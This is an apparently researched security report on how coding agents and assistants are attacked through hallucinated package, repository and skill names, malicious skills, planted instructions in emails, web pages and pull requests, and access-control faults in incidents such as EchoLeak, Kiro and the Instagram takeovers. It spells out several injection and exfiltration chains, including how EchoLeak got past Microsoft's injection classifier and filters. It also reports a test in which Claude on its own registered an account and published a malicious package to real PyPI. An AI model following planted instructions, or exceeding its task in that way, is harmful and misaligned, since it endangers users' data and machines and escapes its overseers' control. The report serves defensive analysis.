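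Some wrong guesses are useless to an attacker, because models often named an existing account unrelated to the project, and an attacker can't register a name that is already taken. In 27% of the queries about recent repositories, the guessed owner didn't exist, so anyone could have registered the name. That figure is a better measure of exposure than the 92%, and it is still several times the rate at which 2026 models invent package names. All six models also sometimes repeated the repository's name as the owner's name, so an attacker could predict many of the useful names without querying a model.

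Models invent web addresses too. According to SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026), researchers at Palo Alto Networks found that different models often invent the same domains. They also found that attackers had registered two of these domains, one resembling a postal service's and the other a bank's.

### Agents that search first

An agent with web access can look up a repository's owner, but products differ widely in how often their agents do so. Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, searched in about 15% of runs, and 82% of the addresses it produced for recent repositories were wrong. In Cursor CLI, four of the six models tested searched in 59–99% of runs and were wrong only 1.5–8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors in Cursor CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31% of runs, and those were the only runs it got right.

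A further 1,500 runs in Cursor CLI tested the effect of wording. Across all of them, 93% of addresses were correct when the agent had searched and 99% were wrong when it hadn't. The agents chose when to search, so the comparison isn't randomised. But a model is very unlikely to name the right owner if that owner wasn't in its training data, so searching probably explains the gap.

The wording of the request affected whether the agent searched, with opposite effects on different models. The table shows how often each model gave the wrong address for the repository used in the full attack, with 20 runs per combination.

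| Request | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clone X" | 6% | 100% | 6% |
| "what's the git clone command for X" | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| "print a shell command to clone X" | 90% | 20% | 100% |

The real risk therefore depends on how people phrase their requests, which these experiments can't measure. If a user pastes the full address, the model has nothing to fill in. Spira and colleagues argue that people naturally use short names because owners' names are often obscure. This is plausible, but they have no data from real users.

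Results also go out of date quickly. With Gemini 3 Flash, a January 2026 version of Cursor CLI gave the wrong address in 65–75% of runs, depending on the wording. The April version was wrong only 6% of the time when told to "clone X", because it nearly always searched. It was still wrong 90% of the time when asked to "print a shell command".

### From fetching to acting

For the full attack, the researchers used a project that makes AirPods work with non-Apple devices. They registered the owner name that models guessed most often, then ran 20 trials per configuration across six coding tools. In 20–65% of trials, the tool fetched their repository and the instructions planted there then made it run their code or misuse its own tools, for example by sending the researchers the conversation. For personal assistants that installed a skill, the range was 40–100%, with ten trials per configuration.

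| Product and model | Fetched the planted resource | Then carried out the instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 6 of 17 | 30% |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 7 | 35% |
| OpenClaw (assistant), GPT-5.4 Codex | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 40% |

Cursor CLI and Copilot Chat have similar totals because Cursor CLI usually fetched the wrong repository but carried out the instructions in only about a third of those cases, while Copilot Chat fetched it less often but then always complied. Searching before fetching would help an agent avoid the wrong repository but would not protect one that reaches a hostile repository some other way. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 Codex inspected the skill's scripts before running them and sometimes refused, whereas the Claude models ran the hidden code every time.

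These rates are rough. Seven fetches in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 59%, and ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 70%. The repository was also a favourable target, because the researchers' chosen address made up 57% of the six models' guesses on average, compared with 23–35% for the five other recent projects whose most common guess was free to register.

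The tests also left out one possible defence, the hosting sites' malware detection, as the paper acknowledges in its limitations. According to its ethics section, the researchers published only harmless copies and added the hostile text on their own machine, but another passage describes placing that text briefly in the public repository.

A result for one product may not hold for another that uses the same model. For *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) planted wrong package names and untrusted sources in projects' setup files and tested nine pairings of tool and model. When an untrusted registry was on the local machine, Claude Opus 4.8 avoided its package in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. When the registry was on the public web, Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the package in 0 of 10 runs in Claude Code and 10 of 10 in Copilot CLI.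 Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first difference to a checkpoint before Claude Code runs a command, and the second to security guidance in Copilot CLI's built-in prompt.

### Skills under the wrong name

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and connect to their messaging apps. It installs skills from a marketplace called ClawHub, where each skill has a display name and a separate, unique address. Spira and colleagues found two ways for the assistant to get from a correct name to an address that nobody had registered:

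- **Dropped words.** The assistant leaves out part of the name, most often the word "skill". With four different models, it never found the marketplace's second-most-downloaded skill in 40 attempts, and 38 of those attempts led to the same unregistered address.
- **Mismatched names.** The display name is very different from the address, so even a user who copies the name from the marketplace page gives the assistant too little to go on.

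In ten trials on each of 14 skills, OpenClaw running Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an unregistered address 91% of the time. ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, two related assistants, had similar results on the three skills tested with them. The researchers selected the 14 skills to fit these two patterns, so the 91% isn't an error rate for the whole marketplace of over 56,000 skills.

Searching is also a weaker safeguard for skills than it was for repositories. ClawHub's search compares the request with text that each skill's publisher wrote, so an attacker can write a description that ranks well. For three skills documented in Chinese, English requests didn't return the genuine skill in the top ten results, and the researchers' copy came first each time.

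### Skills that induce the error

The attacker in these tests waits for a model to guess a wrong package name. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) instead used a malicious skill to steer a model towards a package the attacker chose, an attack they call dependency steering. An agent keeps a skill loaded across tasks, so one malicious skill can affect many ordinary requests.

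Liu and colleagues' software takes a genuine skill and adds a passage that resembles a company's security policy. It then gives the target model coding requests, scores how fully the answers adopt the attacker's package, and reuses the approaches that worked. They tested five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On requests involving a popular package, a direct instruction to use the attacker's package worked 7–88% of the time, depending on the model, and the optimised passage worked 35–100% of the time. On well-known Stack Overflow questions, the optimised passage worked 21–62% of the time.

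These figures count answers that list the package as a dependency. The researchers tested no commercial agent and didn't measure whether anyone's machine would be compromised. The main experiments optimised for success without considering how suspicious the skill looked. When the skill left out the package's name or heavily obscured it, the success rate fell to zero. A reviewer who looks for unfamiliar package names therefore has a reasonable chance of spotting such a skill, although simple disguises, such as splitting the name into pieces, still worked.

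Only two of the eight automatic scanners that the researchers tried classified the skills as malicious. One rated them low risk and five found nothing. After the researchers used feedback from those two scanners to revise a skill, one scanner found no problem and the other downgraded its verdict to "suspicious". The revised skill still worked 66% of the time, down from 90%.

*Harmless Yet Harmful* (Hsu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, uses a skill that no longer names a target package. The skill only encourages the model to be imaginative and thorough, which makes the model invent more packages. The attacker still has to register the resulting names. In three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands), the share of tests in which the agent ran an install of an invented package rose from 1–3% with an ordinary skill to 60–91%. A subtler version reached 28–43%. When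 ten computer science students reviewed the skills, half would have enabled the stronger version and all would have enabled the subtler one.

The Claude Code result may not describe Anthropic's models, because the study's default model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024. When the researchers gave GPT-5, a newer model, a skill optimised on Qwen, the share of its answers containing an invented package rose from 1.3% to 29.3%.

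Hsu and colleagues also report that checking whether packages exist made almost no difference, while an allowlist cut the attack to zero. However, they counted names missing from PyPI, and a check that blocked those names would have brought the count to zero by definition, so their check evidently left the names in the output.

### Proposed fixes and vendors' replies

Spira and colleagues propose requiring agents to search before they fetch anything. Their data support this for repositories, though they didn't test an agent with such a rule. They also suggest that hosting sites forbid different owners from using the same repository name. That would be hard to do while still allowing forks, which are copies of a project that usually keep its name. Reserving the most likely wrong addresses and redirecting them to the real project seems more practical, at least for the few projects that are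 popular at any one time.

Warnings in the prompt help only with the danger they describe. Bagmar and Saraf gave OpenAI's Codex CLI increasingly specific advice about package names and sources. The rate at which Codex detected a hidden untrusted registry rose from 0% to 93%, but it still installed a package version with a known vulnerability every time. They recommend checking names, sources and versions before installation with a fixed procedure that doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

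Most of the companies that Spira and colleagues contacted treated the problem as someone else's responsibility or as outside their security programmes. GitHub replied that creating repositories under available names is expected behaviour, and that the risk comes from how agents behave. Anthropic classed the report as being about model output in other companies' products. Cursor and OpenAI ruled it ineligible for a bounty, and OpenClaw closed it because the attack depends on a trusted user installing the skill. NanoClaw's developers pointed out that their assistant runs in an isolated container, so the attack would reach only what the user had put inside it.

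Google passed the report to a product team, and Cline, which makes another of the coding tools, said it would consider adding warnings. ClawHub agreed that guessed addresses are a supply-chain risk, but said an attacker would also have to get a malicious skill past its security scans. It was considering whether to reserve high-risk names, check new skills for addresses close to existing ones, and make assistants confirm a skill's details before installing it.

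## What registries and documentation files show about real exposure

In product tests, agents often fetched whatever was at an invented address, but the researchers had registered those addresses themselves. Registry entries, download counts and published install instructions give some idea of whether attackers also register such addresses.

Bar Lanyado, whose early tests found very high rates of invented packages, ran one of the first checks outside the laboratory in 2023–24 by registering a harmless package under an invented name. The test showed that an outsider can take such a name. Aikido, a security company, goes further, writing that the test proved the strategy works and that Alibaba was lucky Lanyado found the name before an attacker did. The package's downloads are weaker evidence that an attack would have had victims, because registry mirrors and security scanners fetch new packages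 automatically.

### One invented name in 237 repositories

*npx Confusion*, by Charlie Eriksen of Aikido, documents a later case in more detail. It involves npx, a tool supplied with npm that runs a package's command, downloading the package first if it isn't on the machine. Eriksen's work began in July 2025 with a database tool's documentation, which gave an npx command for a package that didn't exist. Eriksen then searched scripts and introductory files across npm for similar commands, and extended the search to GitHub in December.

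The package name `react-codeshift` appeared in 237 GitHub repositories before anyone had published a package under it. It looks like a blend of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Eriksen registered it with an empty package on January 14, 2026.

Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces all 237 repositories to a single commit from October 17, 2025, which added 47 model-written skills to a public collection. At least two of the skills contained the command. About 100 of the repositories are forks that keep the file in its original place. One user copied the file into more than 30 repositories, and someone translated it into Japanese. Eriksen found no major projects among the 237.

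A model probably invented the package name once or twice, and people copied it. An attacker could have found the name by searching GitHub, without querying a model. Copying also keeps a name in use after newer models have stopped inventing it.

The package had about 74 downloads on the day Eriksen registered it, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. According to Eriksen, unused names normally get 60–100 downloads on the first day, from mirrors and scanners, and none after that. Eriksen attributes the 12 later downloads to agents following the skills. That is plausible, but download counts don't show who made the requests, and people following the same instructions could also have made them. Even if agents made all 12, they averaged only two or three downloads a day.

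A malicious version could still have done damage. npx asks for confirmation before it downloads a package, but Eriksen expects agents to approve, as most people would. npx then runs the package's command immediately, so npm's new default of blocking install scripts would give little protection.

### Six months with a public list of invented names

Copied files show where one invented package name spread. Churilov followed 2,282 invented names for about six months to find out how many of them other people would register. A mistake made part of the study a natural experiment, in which events rather than the researcher decide who or what is exposed.

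On April 29, 2026, Churilov sent the list of names that all five models had invented to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket. The next day, Churilov accidentally put the same list in the study's public repository and an open archive, noticed in July, and didn't remove it completely until November 7. A stranger's copy is still online. If a public list of invented names attracts registrations, people should have registered these names more often than comparable names that were never published.

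The published group contains the 104 names that remain on the list after Churilov's corrections. The main comparison group contains 128 unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented. Churilov wrote down the test before checking any registry and compared only names of similar frequency and length, which left 87 published and 101 unpublished names.

| Comparison | Published names registered | Unpublished names registered | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
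|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0 of 87 | 2 of 101 (2.0%) | −2.0 (−6.9 to +2.5) |
| All invented names | 1 of 104 (1.0%) | 24 of 2,178 (1.1%) | −0.1 (−1.1 to +4.2) |

Publication had no visible effect, but the groups were so small that the test could reliably detect only a very large effect. If 1% of names normally get registered, publication would have had to raise that to about 10.5% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

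The list also had little exposure. People downloaded the archive 20 times and made one public copy of the repository, so attackers may never have seen the list. Thirteen of the 104 names had a wider audience, because Churilov had printed them in earlier versions of the paper. One of those 13 was registered, compared with none of the other 91, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Many of the published names may also have been unavailable. PyPI's security team said that its rules left only 41 of the Python names on the earlier list open to registration. A low registration rate among such names partly reflects the registries' rules, so it is weaker evidence about attackers' interest. The experiment is a poor test of the harm that would follow if attackers were paying attention, and it doesn't show that publishing a list of registrable names is safe.

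The overall count is more informative. Of the 2,282 names, people registered 25 within about six months, 22 on PyPI and three on npm. For the unpublished names, the median time to registration was 89 days. Churilov sorted the 25 by their registry records:

- 22 are ordinary published packages whose contents Churilov did not inspect.
- One carried malware, and npm has replaced it with a placeholder.
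- One is an empty package whose publisher describes it as a name reservation.
- One, from the published list, contains only a package manifest and no code.

The malware case shows that somebody put malicious code under a name that models had already invented, but not that they got the name from a model. The rest are hard to judge without opening the 22 packages, because researchers and defenders also reserve names, and a developer can choose a sensible name for a new project without knowing that a model suggested it first. The study has no comparison group of equally plausible names that models don't invent, so some or all of the 1% could be the ordinary rate at which people register good names.

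Churilov also excluded 161 names from the count because somebody had registered them before a model suggested them in April 2026. Many are probably legitimate packages missing from the older lists that Churilov first used, but any successful slopsquat from 2024 or 2025 would have been excluded too.

### Names that had already hosted malware

Churilov found that the models suggested at least 23 of the excluded names, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. All 23 packages predate the April test, so they are separate from the one malicious registration that followed it.

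Churilov calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting, since models still recommend them after the malware is gone. The 13 npm names are less exposed, because npm holds each one with a security placeholder and outsiders can't publish under it. A user who follows a model's suggestion to install one should get the placeholder. The ten PyPI packages are gone, and whether an attacker could register their names again depends on PyPI's list of prohibited names.

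This history doesn't show that the original attackers were slopsquatting. They may have chosen misspellings of popular packages, as typosquatters have done for years, and models make some of the same misspellings. Models may also have learned some of the names from text written while the malicious packages were available, or from reports about them. In both cases the danger to a user is the same, but the malware wouldn't be evidence that attackers were watching what models invent.

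### Unclaimed names in files written for agents

An agent can also get a bad package name from a company's own website. Many sites now publish an llms.txt file, a plain-text guide for AI agents that lists the important pages. A software product's file often includes install commands, which an agent with shell access can run. Jeremy Howard proposed the format in September 2024. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 of these files. A plugin generated two thirds of them.

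In August 2026 the security company Pandex published a study of what those commands point to. 三村 (2026) describes it in *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク*, an article on a Japanese security news site. According to the article, the researcher Alon Hertz started from about 15,000 companies and collected 8,565 files from 6,214 working domains. Install or setup instructions in these files contained more than 237 references to packages, domains or subdomains that anyone could claim. The match with Eriksen's 237 repositories is a coincidence. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* puts the number of affected sites at 120, or about 2% of the domains.

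The problem is broader than package hallucination. TechRadar lists human error, renamed or abandoned packages and copying mistakes as possible causes, along with documentation that a model invented. The references also include expired domains and abandoned addresses on hosting services. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives a hypothetical example that a check of package names wouldn't catch: a company goes bankrupt, hackers take over its domain, and an old instruction for agents to download and run a script from there remains in place.

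To see whether anything followed the instructions, the researchers registered some of the unclaimed package names and uploaded harmless packages that reported back when installed. The first report arrived within four minutes, from what Hertz identified as a Fortune 500 company's network. A report from a second Fortune 500 company arrived within the hour, followed by "a few dozen more", according to TechRadar. Hertz didn't name the companies because they were still fixing the problem.

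The researchers also tested five configurations of frontier models and two command-line agents. In some cases the task named only a vendor, and the agent found the vendor's documentation by itself and installed an unclaimed package from it. This shows that the attack can work without the user ever seeing the package name, but not how often it would.

According to TechRadar, the researchers named Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes as tools that installed the packages. The cause of the reports from company networks is less clear. 三村 says the test packages reported only that an installation had happened. If so, the report alone couldn't show whether the installer was an agent, an employee or a scanner that installs new packages to examine them. Four minutes is quick for an agent to come across a particular page of documentation, but about what one would expect from an automatic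 scanner. Reports arriving days later from developers' machines would be better evidence that agents had installed the packages.

The study also found a name that someone else had already registered. Documentation from Clerk, which sells login software, told agents to run a command through npx. The command belongs to a Clerk package with a different name. If that package isn't installed, npx looks for a package with the command's name in the public registry, where a stranger had registered one. Clerk has since changed its instructions to name the real package, `@clerk/eslint-plugin`.

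The stranger's motive is uncertain. OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), a July 24 entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a package with no working code that sent a message to an outside server when installed. The security company Mondoo repeats the entry in more detail on its page, listing the message's contents as the user's name, the machine's name, the current folder and the time. The entry calls this a reconnaissance probe, while Mondoo's page gives it the maximum severity score of 10. An attacker might collect such details to choose targets for a second step. But a researcher looking for a bug bounty could send a similar message, and Hertz's own test packages worked on the same principle.

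### Rare or hard to see

These observations could mean either that attackers have made little use of slopsquatting so far or that they use it in ways public records don't reveal.

The best evidence that slopsquatting is rare is that many easy targets went unregistered. `react-codeshift` stayed unclaimed for almost three months after it first appeared in public files. The names in company documentation were still available when the researchers found them, and an attacker could have registered them for free. Of the 104 names that would reach users of all five models, Churilov found only one registered, and that package was empty. If criminals had been registering invented names systematically, they would presumably have taken more of these.

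Registry records are much less informative about brief attacks. Churilov checked the live registries only in November, so if somebody uploaded a package to PyPI in June and deleted it the same day, its name could look as if it had never been used. A malware record might reveal the package, but only if somebody had noticed and reported it.

Sophos, a security company, describes an accident during one of Anthropic's tests. Claude, working in a test environment, found a document that told developers to install a Python package missing from PyPI. It created an email address, registered an account and uploaded a malicious package under that name to the real PyPI. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 systems outside the test downloaded it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs PyPI packages to analyse them. This wasn't a criminal campaign, and if the name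 came only from the test document, few of the downloads can have come from developers looking for the package. But an agent registered the package by itself, and its code ran on a machine outside the test within about an hour.

Classification also hides some cases. The OSV entry for the package linked to Clerk labels it a typosquat, although 三村 points out that the official documentation contained exactly that name. A package registered because models invent its name could get the same label, since the registry doesn't record why the publisher chose the name. The registry also doesn't record whether an installation began with a model's answer, a copied skill or a typing error.

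The first account is better supported as a description of lasting registrations up to November 2026, because large numbers of slopsquats in the registries would have shown up in Churilov's count. We can't usefully limit the number of victims from this evidence, since one well-chosen name could reach more people than a hundred obscure ones. Inspecting the 22 unopened packages would settle part of the question. The registries' logs of failed lookups could settle more, by showing whether somebody registers a missing name soon after people or agents start requesting it.

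## Incidents involving retrieval and delegated access

Package registries don't record who installed a package or why. Incidents involving company data are easier to trace because the company often has to tell customers or a regulator what happened. The clearest cases of prompt injection from 2025 and 2026 still come from researchers testing products, while the best-documented harm to real users came mostly from access-control faults, some of which had little to do with AI.

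### Emails and web pages that assistants retrieve

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's own content, including email. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak that content by sending an employee one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and the public list of software vulnerabilities records it as CVE-2025-32711. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes a chain that runs roughly like this:

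1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later uses Copilot, which retrieves the email as context for an answer.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts internal data into the web address of an image.
4. The image loads automatically, and the request for it carries the data out through a Microsoft service.

The attack uses the employee's own valid access and doesn't require the employee to click on anything. Copilot had no reliable way to check whether an outsider's text should influence what it did with internal documents.

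The attack got past three of Microsoft's other defences. A classifier built to catch prompt injection did not flag the email's wording. A filter that removed outside links did not recognise one way of writing them. A policy restricting which sites the page could contact allowed the Microsoft service that the data went through.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers contacted Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished the fix in May, and the researchers published in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, although both describe an attack that needs no privileges or user interaction.

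EchoLeak shows that several production defences could fail together against a carefully prepared email. It provides little evidence about how often less carefully prepared emails would work.

A lack of known exploitation can also be hard to interpret. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, in which an email with hidden instructions made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature search a connected Gmail inbox and send what it found to an outside address. The attack worked every time in the researchers' controlled tests. The request came from the research agent's servers, so a company that checked only the user's browser and its own monitoring of employees' computers could miss the theft. Microsoft was better able to look for exploitation of EchoLeak because it ran the service.

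An assistant that searches the web draws on pages that anyone can publish. In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain posted a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs on a personal website, with Germain in first place. ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers were repeating the ranking within a day, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

The question was easy to target because hardly any other page addressed it. As in the PoisonedRAG experiments, the models received almost no genuine evidence against the false claim. No access control failed, since Germain was allowed to publish the page and the assistants were allowed to read it. The assistants did not check whether an independent source supported the claim.

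### Hidden text in developers' tools

Coding agents also read text from strangers, and they often do so with a developer's permissions. Kiro is Amazon's code editor with a built-in agent. Working with Kodem Security, the security company Intezer (2026) showed that hidden text on a web page could run code on the computer of a developer using Kiro. The developer only had to make a routine request, such as asking for a summary of online documentation.

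The hidden text made Kiro change its own settings file, which lists the MCP servers it should start. Kiro then ran a program of the attacker's choosing on the developer's machine as if it were one of those servers, without needing a person's approval. In some cases a window asked the developer to approve the new settings, but Intezer found that Kiro loaded them whatever the developer answered.

The researchers published their findings in July 2026. Smith reports in *AWS Kiro Flaw Turned Hidden Web Text Into Code Execution* that the researchers confirmed the flaw in versions 0.9.2 and 0.10.16 and verified the fix in 0.11.130. The report describes a controlled test, so there were no victims.

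Amazon had fixed a similar problem before. In August 2025, it announced a version of Kiro that required human confirmation before injected instructions could run code through the editor's settings files, but only if the developer had chosen Supervised mode (AWS, 2025). Another bulletin in June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), covered crafted instructions that made Kiro write to files whose commands run when a developer opens a folder. An agent that can write to many files has many ways to run code, and finding them all in advance seems hard.

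*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes a similar demonstration using Microsoft's official MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service where teams store and review code. An attacker hides instructions in a pull request. When a reviewer asks an agent to look at the request, the agent can follow them and fetch sensitive information using the reviewer's permissions. The attacker may have no permission to read that information, which makes this a confused deputy even in the narrow sense.

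Microsoft's threat researchers saw injection attempts outside the laboratory, in public code repositories that used AI agents from several vendors. In one attempt, somebody disguised instructions as a feature request on a copy of a large documentation project. The project's AI bot found the right file and added hidden code to it. If a maintainer had merged the change, the code could have stolen login tokens from visitors to the documentation site. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to test which instructions worked. The person may have been a researcher, and there is no known victim.

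Those attempts led Microsoft to examine Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs an agent on incoming bug reports and proposed changes. The software could isolate the agent's shell commands and remove stored credentials before running them. But the agent's file-reading tool worked outside that isolation, so injected text could make the agent read the credentials from a system file. Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to such files six days later.

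### The Instagram takeovers

In spring 2026 attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant, which helps people who can't log in and could email them a password reset link. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system did not properly check whether the email address matched the one on the account. An attacker could name somebody else's account, give a new address and receive the link. The attacker could then set a password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

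The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected in total. It dates the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31, so attackers could exploit the fault for about six weeks. Meta calls its figure of 37 users in Nebraska an upper bound because some owners may have reset their own passwords, and the national total is presumably an upper bound for the same reason. The accounts reportedly included those of the Obama White House, the retailer Sephora and a senior US Space Force official. SecurityWeek reports that criminals sold many prominent accounts. The attackers could read private messages, but Meta did not know what, if anything, they had read.

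Meta switched the assistant off on the day it discovered the attack, cancelled outstanding reset links and made affected users prove their identity again. The company said it would fix the email check before bringing the assistant back.

Sources disagree on whether the attackers misled a model. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, writes that hackers repeatedly tricked the chatbot. Meta wrote in its letter that the AI tool "worked properly" and that the bug was in a separate piece of code, a description in which it has an obvious interest. Other details are also in dispute. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, cites reporting by 404 Media that attackers used the assistant to change an account's email address and could then complete two-factor authentication. If so, two-factor authentication gave less protection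 than Meta's letter implies.

In both versions, the main fault is that the system had authority over every account and used it for people who had not shown that they owned the account they named. Tymshare's compiler had much the same fault in how it handled its billing file. The attackers were the assistant's users and asked directly for what they wanted, so the attack wasn't prompt injection. A better-trained model might have refused some of them, but a password reset shouldn't depend on a model's judgement about who is asking.

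### Asana's mixed-up customers

Asana, which makes work-management software, exposed customers' data through a bug, without any attacker. On May 1, 2025 it released an MCP server that let customers query their Asana data from AI applications. The bug was probably there from the start, according to UpGuard's timeline, and Asana found it on June 4. Until then, people using the server may have been able to see other organisations' tasks, project details, comments and uploaded files, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025).

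An ordinary request from a legitimate customer exposed the data. SANS's *NewsBites* attributes the exposure to incomplete access control, which let users open permitted types of data in other customers' accounts. The server apparently checked the type of data but not always which customer it belonged to. The exposure did not involve misleading a model, and an ordinary program sending the same requests would presumably have received the same data.

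Asana took the server down and corrected the code. Jessica Lyons reports in The Register that the server stayed offline from June 5 to June 17.

Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers. But UpGuard notes that Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the MCP server, a month-old feature. The estimate may therefore be the number of customers who had tried the server, and the number whose data others saw could be much lower.

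### Tokens stolen from Drift

Salesloft sells an AI chat agent called Drift. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of their clients, so Drift held access tokens for those accounts. In August 2025, thieves used the tokens to copy the records.

Salesloft, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, said intruders had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025, downloaded code and added a guest user. They later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

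Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) described the next stage of the attack in a report for Google, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. From August 8 to at least August 18, the thieves exported large volumes of data from corporate Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and cloud access keys that might open other systems. They also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

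The thieves used Drift's tokens without needing to send its chat agent a message. They used them at Salesforce, the service the tokens were meant for, so checking the tokens' audience would not have helped. Salesforce would have needed some way to tell that the caller wasn't Drift. Larsen and colleagues linked 20 network addresses to the thieves, and 18 were exits from Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A rule that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers would probably have stopped much of the attack.

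On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Eight days later, Google advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the product as potentially compromised. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that customers who connected Drift were in effect also trusting Salesloft's cloud, probably without thinking of it that way. Any connected application can create this dependence, but agents make it more common because they need access to many services to be useful.

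### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves stole $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The company says the attack involved a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). The attackers had access to engineers' computers for months before the theft, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). Unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours. Radar Digital puts the amount blocked at $2.85 billion.

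Binance had replenished 98% of the affected assets by October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), though this doesn't mean it recovered the stolen coins. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that the company also rebuilt systems and retired credentials connected to the affected engineers.

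Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered. Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (2026) blames employees in its headline for "vibe coding", which means having AI write software from loose descriptions. The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was that the victim had an AI tool for the attackers to use, and that the other steps needed no AI.

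Segal's reading fits Binance's account better. Fake recruiters and tampered downloads can work against a developer who writes all their code by hand. The internal tool still seems to have helped the attackers get closer to the wallets. EconoTimes describes it as a route to the wallet engineers' devices, and Radar Digital as a route to the wallet systems.

Neither description shows whether anyone misled the model. An attacker with an engineer's stolen login could have asked the tool for things the engineer was allowed to have, which would be an ordinary use of stolen access. Or the attacker could have planted text that made the tool misuse permissions the engineer didn't have, which would make the tool a confused deputy. The theft is good evidence that an internal AI tool can help an intruder, but it can't yet be counted as a case of prompt injection.

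### Misled models and ordinary faults

| Case | Entry point | Authority used | Missing check | Type of event | Misled model needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | The employee's | Whether an outsider's text may direct Copilot | Demonstration | Yes |
| Planted ranking | Web page | None | Whether another source agrees | Demonstration | Yes, by a falsehood |
| Kiro | Web page | The developer's | Approval of new settings | Demonstration | Yes |
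| Azure DevOps | Pull request | The reviewer's | Whether the reviewer wanted the information | Demonstration | Yes |
| Instagram | Request to the assistant | The support system's | Whether the email address matched the account | Attack on up to 20,225 users | No, according to Meta |
| Asana | Ordinary customer request | The MCP server's | Which customer owned the data | Accident, about 1,000 customers | No |
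| Salesloft Drift | GitHub account | Drift's, through stolen tokens | Whether the caller was Drift | Attack on over 700 organisations, potentially | No |
| Binance | Fake interview and tampered tool | Engineers' and the AI tool's | Unclear | Theft of $6.34 billion | Unclear |

The four cases that clearly depended on misleading a model were all demonstrations, with no confirmed victims. This may be because criminals choose easier methods. EchoLeak required getting around several defences, whereas the Instagram attackers only had to ask, and some shared videos of how to do it. Exploiting a missing check is also more predictable, because a model may ignore an injected instruction on one run and follow it on the next.

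That difference may not last. Attackers turn to harder methods when companies block the easy ones, and the attempts Microsoft saw in public repositories suggest some people are already practising the harder ones.

### Limits of incident reports

A success rate can't be calculated for these cases because nobody has published the number of attempts. Google gave a figure of 700 organisations but not the number of Drift customers who had connected Salesforce, and Meta gave a total but not the number of requests that failed. These figures therefore aren't comparable with laboratory results, and they don't show that one company's assistant is safer than another's.

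The company at fault also controls most of the detail that becomes public. When CyberScoop covered Salesloft's account of the theft, Salesloft had not explained how intruders got into its GitHub account or moved from there to Drift's cloud. SpecterOps attributes the move to Drift's cloud to cloud credentials that Salesloft kept in GitHub. Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error, according to Lyons. EchoLeak has no known victims, but its public record is much fuller than that of some incidents that affected hundreds of organisations, because outsiders found it and had good reason to publish each step.

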